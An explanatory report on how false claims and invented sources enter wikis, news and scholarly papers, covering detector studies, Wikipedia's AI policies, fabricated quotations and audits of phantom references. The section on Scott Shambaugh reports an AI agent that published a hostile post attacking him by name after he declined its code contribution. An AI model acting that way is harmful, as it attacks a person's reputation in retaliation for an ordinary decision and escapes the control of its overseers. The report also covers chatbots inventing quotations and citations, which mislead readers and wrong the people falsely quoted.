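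Riehl never published the claim about Walters, but coverage of the lawsuit in the legal and national press put the word "embezzling" beside Walters's name. Such reports nearly always add that the accusation is false, but they can still blur the details. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard's answers, including a claimed link between Starbuck and a white supremacist. In the ruling, those answers from 2023 are only background. The 22 statements at issue all date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

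The German practice of withholding names reduces the risk somewhat. Pfitzer does not name the doctor, so a search tool that finds the article can't use it to link him to the conviction again. The published Munich judgment blanks out many names, although the publisher's name remains in several places. American rulings normally name everyone. The ruling in Starbuck's case contains the sentence "Google AI stated Starbuck was involved in the January 6, 2021 riot", and a summary that dropped the first three words would repeat the accusation as fact.

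## Invented material in wikis and news

False claims about people entered encyclopedias long before chatbots could supply them. In 2014, an anonymous editor added to Wikipedia's article on the British comedian Dave Gorman that he had once put his career on hold for a sponsored hitchhike through Pacific Rim countries. When someone questioned the claim, an editor cited an article in *The Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, that had been published after the claim appeared on Wikipedia. Gorman denied the story on his television programme in November 2016.

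Presumably a journalist had looked Gorman up on Wikipedia and not mentioned it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named this kind of circular sourcing "citogenesis" three years earlier. Wikipedia's usual check can't catch it, because editors ask whether a claim is verifiable, meaning that readers can find it in the cited source. The *Echo* did report the hitchhike, so only the dates showed that the sourcing was circular.

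A circular source can also be very hard to remove. In 2009 an editor entered 1991 as the release year of a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources confirmed several times that the watch came out in 1989, but the wrong year stayed because the BBC is normally reliable. Editors restored the right year only in 2019, after a television station reported on the mix-up and gave them something to cite. Maren Quillby can point to a public register, but she would still need an editor willing to trust it over a newspaper.

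Chatbots mainly change how such a falsehood starts. Somebody had to make up Gorman's hitchhike, but an editor who pastes in a chatbot's answer can add a false claim in good faith, with a citation attached.

### How much of Wikipedia is machine-written

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors over 2,909 English articles that editors had created in August 2024. One of them, GPTZero, is a commercial product whose makers don't disclose its method. The other, Binoculars, is open, and gives each text a score:

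B = log PPL / log X-PPL

PPL (perplexity) measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. X-PPL (cross-perplexity) measures how poorly one model's predictions match another's for the same text, which corrects for subjects where the wording is hard to predict no matter who writes it. A low score means that the words are about as predictable as those a model would generate, so the detector flags the text. Neither measure depends on whether the text is true, so "Quillby lost her licence in 2019" and "Quillby renewed her licence in 2019" could score almost the same.

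Brooks and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with language models. GPTZero then flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the 1% of false alarms gave 4.36%, which is a lower bound because detectors also miss some machine-written text. If f is the share flagged, a the false-alarm rate and s the share of machine-written articles that the detector catches, the true share p is

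p = (f − a) / (s − a)

These figures imply that 4.4% of the new articles were machine-written if the detector caught all of them, and 8.9% if it caught only half. Brooks and colleagues did not estimate the share it caught, because they would have had to imitate all the ways editors use AI.

The estimate is much more reliable for the whole sample than for any one article. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 29 false alarms among 2,909 articles, nearly a fifth of the 156 that GPTZero flagged. The 45 articles that both detectors flagged are better evidence, because the detectors would both have flagged only about five if their errors were independent.

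Brooks and colleagues found that, of those 45, eight advertised something and eight pushed a political viewpoint. One described a British country estate with notable former residents. A moderator deleted it after finding that nearly all its links were dead, that one was labelled "fictional", and that the house was for sale. Another covered a criminal case still before the courts in India, and moderators had added a reminder that suspects are innocent until proven guilty. But others were well structured, with good references, and were written by people who seemed to know their subject and to be using AI as a writing tool.

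Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, has published more recent figures. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram, a newer commercial detector, flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 articles that Wiki Education's participants had created since 2022. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of students' contributions peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%, after the organisation began warning students whose text the detector flagged. That second figure includes drafts and exercises, which produce most of the flags and may never reach a live article. Supervised students also differ from other editors, so neither figure is an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

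Elsewhere on the web, machine-written text is much more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This estimate corrects for the detector's errors; without that correction, the count was substantially higher, even for the years before ChatGPT. A Wikipedia editor searching online for a source to support a doubtful line is therefore quite likely to find more machine-written text.

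Detectors remain a poor way to judge a single page. Pew Research Center compared two versions of Pangram and found that they agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance alone because both labeled most pages as human-written. The chance figure is implied by the reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.61. False alarms may also be more common for some writers than for others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) examines one group at risk, although it used a detector from 2019, long before Pangram. Human reviewers who rely on style face the same difficulty because, according to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, models learned their habits from human writing, including Wikipedia.

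### Real sources that don't support the claim

Wiki Education found few references to nonexistent sources in the 178 articles it flagged as AI-written. Much more often, a plausible sentence cited a real source that didn't support it, according to the summary of the findings in hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem, according to a passage from Wiki Education that a commenter quoted on Hacker News (2026).

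Such mismatches are harder to catch than dead links. If the line about Quillby cited the licensing board's real annual report for 2019, somebody would have to read the report to find out that she isn't in it.

Wiki Education therefore treats a flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Text that passes this check can return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This approach depends on flagged text being unusually likely to fail, which has been Wiki Education's experience. It doesn't catch false text that the detector classifies as human, and Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much of that there is.

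Nobody seems to have published the edit history of an AI-made falsehood in a living person's biography. The nearest example is a set of articles on Albanian history that Brooks and colleagues traced to one user. Within about a day in August 2024, the user created three articles that both detectors flagged, including a biography of Elez Isufi, a military leader who died in 1924. On the second day, the user changed the recorded outcome of a conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and deleted supporting text. Less than an hour later, a new article appeared on an uprising in the same region, also giving an Albanian victory. Moderators later deleted the flagged articles and banned the user for operating several accounts. Brooks and colleagues did not check whether the biography was accurate, so the case does not show how a false accusation survives on Wikipedia, though it does show how one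 person can use AI to make Wikipedia articles appear to confirm each other.

### Wikipedia's new rules

Until August 2025, deleting a bad Wikipedia article usually took a week of discussion, during which its author could generate many more. Editors then let administrators delete some AI-generated articles immediately. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, administrators can do this when an article contains a phrase that a chatbot would address to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a fabricated or plainly unrelated citation, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

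A guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), then told Wikipedia editors not to use large language models to generate new articles from scratch. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that this left editors free to add machine-written paragraphs to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to close this gap. The new guideline prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. According to Quartz, editors may still use them for basic copyediting of their own text, and for translation into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result. The guideline also warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot.

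Editors have since made it easier to remove edits by people who repeatedly use AI. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo a person's edits without reviewing each one if they have established that the person has a history of using AI. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check it against its sources. Some accurate text will be lost this way, but that seems acceptable when the text makes accusations.

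Wikipedia already had a policy on biographies of living persons, which requires particular care with material about living people on any page, including drafts and the pages where editors hold discussions. Wikipedia's page on large language models adds that machine-written text can sound neutral when it isn't, and lists biographies of living people as a particular concern.

Wikipedia's new rules cover machine-written text and might not have stopped the volunteer from adding the story of Quillby's lost licence there instead of to the town wiki. Speedy deletion removes whole pages, so it wouldn't apply to one sentence in an existing article. The ban on AI text wouldn't apply either if he had heard the story from a neighbour and written the sentence himself. The policy on living people would probably keep out an unsourced accusation. But if a local news site had already picked up the story,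 he could cite that, and the sentence would then be human-written, properly referenced and verifiable. The town wiki may have none of these rules.

### Encyclopedias written by AI

On Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, the language model Grok writes or rewrites the articles, and people can suggest changes. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia tends to include Wikipedia pages that are widely read. Among the pages it includes, Grok was more likely to rewrite, instead of copy, those with many references and those that editors had often changed and changed back.

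This selection probably spares Quillby, since few people read about provincial dentists, but it is less reassuring for people in public life. Editors undo one another's changes most often where they disagree, and in a biography they may well disagree about an accusation. The wording they settle on can be a careful compromise, full of the hedges and attributions that models tended to drop in the retelling experiments. The study measured which pages Grok rewrote but did not test whether the rewriting introduced errors about anyone, so the danger to public figures is a guess based on two separate findings.

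False claims can also be hard to correct. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of how Grokipedia chooses its authorities, cites a report in the legal publication *Lawfare* that the site stopped reviewing suggested edits in April without announcing it. If so, someone falsely described in a Grokipedia article could have submitted a correction that nobody would review, whereas on Wikipedia they could at least argue with a human editor.

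### Machine-written news and false news

Newspapers matter to this route because encyclopedias cite them. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, meaning some passages looked human and others didn't. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but their check on false alarms is convincing. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, about 1% of the flagged news articles would be false alarms.

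Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, which have fewer editors, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. The rate was 5.2% for stories about crime, law and justice and 27.7% for weather reports. Readers could seldom tell, since only seven articles in a sample of 200 flagged ones, each from a different newspaper, disclosed AI use.

The share has probably risen since, though nobody has repeated the survey. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, and a later version of Pangram labelled 188 of them as AI. That is twice the earlier rate, but it doesn't measure growth, because the researchers assembled the sample to compare detectors, and it covers two days and includes opinion pieces.

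None of this shows how much of the news is false, so Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical errors were invented quotations and wrong statistics or dates. An article that Pangram labels AI-generated is therefore much more likely to contain a falsehood, which supports Wiki Education's use of the detector to flag text for checking.

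Most articles with a hallucinated claim may be labelled human-written, because that group is much larger. In 1,000 articles like those in the survey, about 52 would be labelled AI-generated, and 41% of those, or 21, would contain a hallucinated claim. About 909 would be labelled human-written, and 5% of those, or 45, would contain one. Leaving aside the mixed articles, which Russell and colleagues did not check in this way, an editor who rejected everything labelled AI-generated would still print two thirds of the articles with a hallucinated claim. The 5% rests on only five articles, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. But even at half, the human-labelled group would contribute about as many as the AI-labelled group.

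Some of those errors may be ordinary human mistakes, and others may have come from a chatbot and been reworded by a reporter. Russell and colleagues also describe the opposite situation in a *Calexico Chronicle* article, which Pangram classed as human but which contained a quotation that looked machine-written. They think the person quoted probably gave it to the reporter in that form, which would make it a genuine quotation even though a machine wrote the words.

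These results count both for and against the sceptics' expectation that publishers' controls will keep AI errors out of the news. Errors do get published, and more often in machine-written text. But a wrong date in a business story is much less serious than an accusation, and Russell and colleagues don't report how many of the errors damaged anyone's reputation.

### Experts who don't exist

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, reported that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The site, which has no connection with *USA Today*, didn't respond when EFF tried its listed contacts. On 9 June the site published another story, which quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director.

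EFF can't be sure that a language model invented these people, though the pattern fits. There is better evidence in a case EFF described the previous year, in September 2025. The technology site WinBuzzer had published a story with a quotation from Corynne McSherry, a real member of EFF's staff, that she had never said. The story linked to a source article supposedly by her, but the link was fake and she had written no such article. When EFF complained, the site's founder, who had written the story, admitted that the quotation was bogus and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

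By then he had used the quotation again in two later stories, one in July and one in August. No second outlet was involved, but anyone who searched for McSherry's views would have found three articles containing the same quotation. A writer's own articles can provide false confirmation, much as the Albanian articles did on Wikipedia.

EFF found similar quotations on other sites. The Arabian Post removed an article quoting an invented EFF advocate after EFF alerted an editor. WebProNews didn't reply to EFF about a false quotation from July. The article later disappeared from its site, though a copy survives in the Internet Archive. In September, WebProNews misquoted another EFF staff member.

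An invented expert can harm real people who share the expert's name. One of News-USA Today's invented experts was called Emma Rodriguez, and a real Emma Rodriguez applying for a job may appear to have spoken for a campaign group. Falsely quoting a real person does more direct harm. EFF complained that such quotations misstate its positions, and a falsely quoted lawyer risks more than embarrassment, because her opponents can cite the opinions attributed to her.

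Careful people publish invented quotations too. Vandermeersch, a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis, attributed such quotations to eight real commentators, academics and journalists, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A reporter found fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts from his newsletter, and Mediahuis suspended him.

### Scott Shambaugh and the agent

The case of Scott Shambaugh is the closest on record to a retelling chain that mixes people and machines, which no experiment has yet created. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks online with little supervision) offered a small improvement to matplotlib's code through an account called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh declined because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions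 and had set this task aside for beginners.

The agent's website then carried a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The post accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026) and gatekeeping (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). It was largely a distortion of true events, since the rejection had happened, but Shambaugh says the agent's posts also contained obvious hallucinations. In his first reply, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he hoped that a person who found the post would ask him about it or read the original discussion, but he was less sure how another AI agent would interpret it.

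It is uncertain how far a person was behind the attack, and 404 Media thought at the time that there was no way of knowing. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without instruction at 75%, that its owner directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence against a human pretending to be an AI, but weaker evidence about the owner, who could have sent the agent a message at any point.

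On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack. It attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that were not there. In one, he supposedly warned that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record".

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had tried to read his blog, which blocks AI tools, and had made up quotations when it failed. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports a different account from Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. Edwards was working in bed with a fever and tried an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. The tool refused, apparently because the blog post discussed harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he took for Shambaugh's own words. On this account, the model had the real text, so the quotations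 were distortions of a source rather than pure inventions. That may be why nobody caught them before publication, since they sounded like Shambaugh and expressed roughly what he thought.

Edwards also said that he and his co-author had written the article themselves. If so, a detector would very probably have classed it as human-written, and an audit like the one by Russell and colleagues would have counted it as having no AI use.

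Ars Technica took the article down soon after Shambaugh objected. 404 Media reports that it did so later the same Friday, and MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also dates a first retraction to that day. TheWrap dates the removal two days later, probably because the editor's explanation appeared then. In its *Editor’s Note* (2026), Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of its standards. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month, as Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

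Some people took the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt, so Shambaugh asked for the original text to go back up with the precise reason for the retraction. He also reproduced one of the false quotations on his blog in order to disown it, so a fact-checker who searches the blog for that sentence today will find it there.

The agent's post was hostile, but the second system added no new accusation. It attributed words to the victim that he hadn't used, and those words supported his side of the argument. This case doesn't support the idea that claims escalate from one AI system to the next, though one case can't rule it out.

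The agent's post persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the post rather than to his account or the original discussion. He wasn't counting systematically, and people who comment online aren't typical readers. Still, his observation fits the experiments in which people judged claims by the information they were shown.

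### Who catches the error

In nearly all of these cases, the misrepresented person or organisation found the error or at least pressed for its removal. As far as the record shows, editors seldom caught errors before publication, but any they did catch would not have become cases.

| False material | Who exposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from McSherry, WinBuzzer | EFF | The writer had reused it twice in two months, then admitted it was false |
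| Invented EFF advocate, Arabian Post | EFF | The site removed the article |
| Invented EFF staff, News-USA Today | EFF | No reply, then another invented name |
| Quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter | A reporter | His employer suspended him |
| Quotations from Shambaugh, Ars Technica | Shambaugh | The site withdrew the article, apparently within hours |
| The agent's post about Shambaugh | Shambaugh | It stayed up after the agent had published an apology |

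Corrections seem to come faster when someone has a reputation to protect. Ars Technica had a named reporter, an editor and more than 1,300 commenters on its apology, and Shambaugh called its response an example of the system working. News-USA Today had no one who would answer an email. Altay and colleagues made the same point about rumours, which are more accurate when listeners know whom to blame.

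Quillby would have to find the line about her before she could complain, and she doesn't have EFF's staff or the large readership that Shambaugh's account attracted. Shambaugh understood at once what had attacked him and spent hours that day writing a reply, but he doubts that the next thousand people will be as well prepared.

A survey of AI-written text would miss a volunteer's sentence about a lost licence, because the sentence is short and written by a human. Brooks and colleagues, for instance, excluded articles under 100 words. A more useful audit would look at accusations against living people, whoever wrote them, and check whether the cited source supports each one. It would then compare dates, as somebody eventually did for the claim about Gorman's hitchhike, to see whether the claim appeared on the wiki before it appeared in the newspaper.

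## Invented references in scholarly papers

In late 2025, an author submitted a paper to an academic journal, citing an article called "Education governance and datafication" and attributing it to Ben Williamson, one of the journal's editors. Williamson says he never wrote it (*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, 2026), although he does write about education, governance and datafication and has published in the journal named in the reference.

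Phantom references like this one are the best-measured way that invented material enters the record. A person has to investigate a sentence about Maren Quillby to find out whether it is true, but a program can check whether a cited publication exists by searching for its title in databases of hundreds of millions of publications. Many phantom references also credit real researchers with work that nobody did.

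### Two large audits

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, covering January 2023 to February 2026. The researchers could check 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one indexed paper. Their program compared each reference's title with the title under its identifier. If the titles differed, the program filtered out formatting slips, partly with a language model, then searched four databases for the cited title. It classed the reference as fabricated if no database had it.

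The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabricated. Their check couldn't show how many fabricated references the program missed.

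Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. They estimated that these four collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 if the trends up to August continued. By August, 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were hallucinated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

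Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of every reference, whether or not it had an identifier. Some real works are missing from the databases, and software misreads some titles, so a share of references had failed to match long before ChatGPT. They treated that earlier share as a baseline:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2022 and 13 in every 1,000 failed in 2025. The method would count three of the 13 as hallucinated, but it couldn't identify which three.

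### Why the totals differ

The larger total partly reflects the wider range of subjects, but the two audits' results differ even for PubMed Central. Papers from that archive in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a hallucination rate of 0.27% works out to nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about 1/27 as many.

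Most of that gap probably comes from the rule about identifiers. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch a phantom reference only if it had acquired another paper's identifier. They excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports, but many phantoms would also be in that group. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers' or the archive's software had attached many of the wrong identifiers by matching references too loosely. The same reader described a materials science article with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The audit could not have found that article because PubMed doesn't index the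 journal.

The baseline method has the opposite weakness. If anything else made references harder to match after 2022, Zhao and colleagues would have counted the increase as hallucination. They have evidence that language models are a major cause, since hallucinated references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.441), and the same pattern held for individual papers. Topaz and colleagues are more cautious about the cause and also mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

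The smaller total is therefore almost certainly too low. The larger one is a better guide to the scale of the problem, though it depends more on assumptions. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024.

### Real papers that look invented

An audit can also mistake real references for phantoms. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of research on language models didn't lead to any paper. Its author withdrew that figure in November. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the software read the references from PDF files and often joined a valid identifier to the text after it. The combined string didn't lead to any paper, so the audit recorded the reference as a phantom.

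İlter then read the same reference lists from the surveys' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 "phantoms" in the first audit. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine carried the real work's correct identifier, so a program that checked only identifiers would have passed them.

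Checking tools still raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on 104 references, of which 33 had real problems. One tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. Phantoms are so rare that even a much better tool would raise mostly false alarms. If 0.3% of references are phantoms, and a tool catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 23% of its flags will be correct.

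Checking references by hand makes an audit more accurate but limits how much it can cover. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes searching by hand for references that several databases and a language model had failed to find, as part of an audit of articles by researchers at Dutch universities. Fewer than one in ten of these references were phantoms. The others included works from before the internet, translated titles and forthcoming articles. The audit confirmed 748 phantom references in 208 peer-reviewed articles, 72% of which had appeared in recognised journals.

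### What peer review lets through

Peer reviewers seldom look up every reference, though they are supposed to know the literature in their field. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker on the final versions of papers accepted by four leading computer science conferences. They counted references to works that don't exist or that were credited to substantially the wrong authors, but not small errors such as a wrong year. At two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, about one in 20 of the 2025 papers had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers had them too.

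RefChecker's many false alarms in the small test by Badalova and Mayr don't refute this result. Russinovich and colleagues searched the web again for each doubtful reference before counting it, and they usually found fewer than 1% of references to be hallucinated. That rate would be impossible if their procedure had flagged half of the sound references.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined another group of conferences, on language technology, and found 20 papers with invented references in 2024 and 275 in 2025. Most had only a few among real references, which makes the invented ones easy to overlook.

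*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), written for the journal Nature, describes an analysis of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company Grounded AI ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and Nature's reporters checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to an apparently nonexistent work. If the rate across the whole sample held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number is probably higher, because the reporters didn't check several hundred others that the company's tool had also rated as risky.

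Naddaf and Quill also tell the story of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies how to spot fabricated papers. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, notified him that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed Nature as the publisher, and its identifier didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors explained that ChatGPT had helped to find references and that this one was a corrupted suggestion added by accident. The reference distorted a real source, as did ChatGPT's false account of the lawsuit that supposedly involved Mark Walters.

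The audits give very different rates, partly because they count different things:

| Audit | Publications | Affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 1 in 458 | At least one fabricated reference with an identifier |
| Veerbeek | Articles from Dutch universities, most recent period | 1 in 200 | Phantoms confirmed by hand, in articles with at least two untraceable references |
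| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | About 1 in 62 | At least one invalid reference, among the 100 most suspicious publications |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Language technology conferences, 2025 | About 1 in 39 | At least one hallucinated reference |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 1 in 20 | At least two likely hallucinated references |

Sources differ on how many invented references publishers catch. Grounded AI's chief executive told Nature that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. But Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

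Both findings can be true, because publishers reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom repair the reference lists of those they accept. Similarly, manuscripts that arXiv moderators rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through.

### Who receives the false credit

Zhao and colleagues also looked at whom the hallucinated references on arXiv credited. They linked the named authors to existing publication profiles. To avoid confusing people with the same name, they accepted a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to that person's own work. They couldn't tell which unmatched references were hallucinated, so they gave each one a probability based on the baseline. In the earlier example, each of the 13 unmatched references would have a 3 in 13 (23%) chance of being hallucinated.

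Authors in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to have a profile, so some of the names were probably invented as well. Those who did have one had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. A plausible reason for their prominence is that prominent researchers' names appear beside their subjects more often in the training text. The same kind of association led models to confuse similar scientists.

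Crediting real people with invented papers could sometimes do harm. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on a surgical technique that had 30 references, 18 of them fabricated and attributed to real urologists. A surgeon who relied on one of them would be trusting a result because of the reputation of a colleague who never reported it. An invented source can also support an accusation, as the nonexistent *Washington Post* article did for the claim about Jonathan Turley.

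But nobody can use these rates to estimate how often defamatory claims enter the record, because a reference is rarely an accusation. When an author asks a chatbot for 40 references, it could invent any of them, and there is no obvious reason for it to refuse. Few people ask for accusations against a named dentist, and models often decline such requests. The people affected also differ, since false credit tends to go to researchers with long publication lists, and Quillby has published nothing.

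Zhao and colleagues argue that similar errors are probably more common in journalism and legal filings, where no index exists for checking each claim. Such errors are probably harder to catch there, but we can't infer from that how many of them are accusations. A poorly checked newspaper will contain few false accusations if its writers' tools seldom produce any.

### Are phantom references copied?

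When Williamson searched for the article he hadn't written, he found a second version with a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal and year. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a version credited to both researchers that had 43 citations on Google Scholar.

Tay, a librarian, explains how a nonexistent article can collect citations. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "CITATION". This is useful for works that exist only in print. But a researcher who finds such an entry for a nonexistent article may take it as evidence that the article exists and cite it, which adds to its citation count. The same circular sourcing kept Dave Gorman's hitchhike on Wikipedia. Chatbots can make this mistake too. When Tay asked a free version of ChatGPT to find the article, it said that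 the article existed and pointed to a journal page that only cited it.

Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of unmatched references that already had an entry of this kind on Google Scholar. The rate rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections. These entries show that phantom references are getting into the tools researchers use to check citations, but they don't prove that anyone copied the references from there.

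Two authors who ask a chatbot about the same subject may each receive the same invented reference. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the Williamson and Piattoeva reference, which concluded that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The two versions Williamson found differ in their details, which looks more like a model producing variations than people copying one another's reference lists.

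Identical mistakes would be better evidence of copying, especially if the later paper also cites the earlier one. İlter suggests tracing phantom references by their distinctive combinations of title, authors and identifier, but calls the question of copying open. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz says other papers already cite some of the fabricated references from the biomedical audit, but the article gives no count.

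The audits may also miss phantom references that have been copied. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited a work with the same title, so the more often people repeat an invented reference, the less likely this method is to count it as invented. A phantom with 43 citations might well pass.

Phantom references can spread without language models. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes one that someone made up to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's reference format. That reference received nearly 400 citations in journal articles and conference papers because of careless writing and poor quality control.

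Tay suspects that people also contributed to the reference to Williamson and Piattoeva, because some papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That evidence is weaker. Tay warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources and may be misdated. A paper from 2019 also couldn't have cited either of the versions Williamson found, which are dated 2021 and 2022.

Still, Tay is right more broadly that careless copying is an old habit, and that Google Scholar's entries made it easier long before chatbots. The audits are compatible with this, because their baseline method counts only errors above the earlier level. Language models seem to have greatly increased the supply of phantom references, but nobody has yet measured whether people now copy them more often.

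Some search tools, such as Consensus and Undermind, avoid fabricated references by retrieving papers from academic databases before a model writes anything. In a later test, Tay checked 100 references from the two tools and found none that was fabricated, though some had minor errors. A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, as Wiki Education often found on Wikipedia.

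### Correction or retraction

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in the biomedical audit, according to Retraction Watch. Many of the papers were only months old by then, and their publishers may not have known about the invented references, so the figure partly reflects how seldom anyone notices them.

Correction can be fairly quick when somebody notices the error. Cabanac reported the dental paper in January 2026, and by March the journal had corrected it to cite his real preprint. He found the paper through an automatic alert, but no service tells a dentist when somebody has written about her.

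Editors and ethicists disagree about whether to retract papers with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue for retraction whenever a hallucinated reference appears. They say that authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper, and that the threat of retraction would make other authors check their references. David Resnik, a research ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, replies that the decision should depend on how much the reference matters to the results, and Topaz agrees. In the biomedical audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes that call for a correction.

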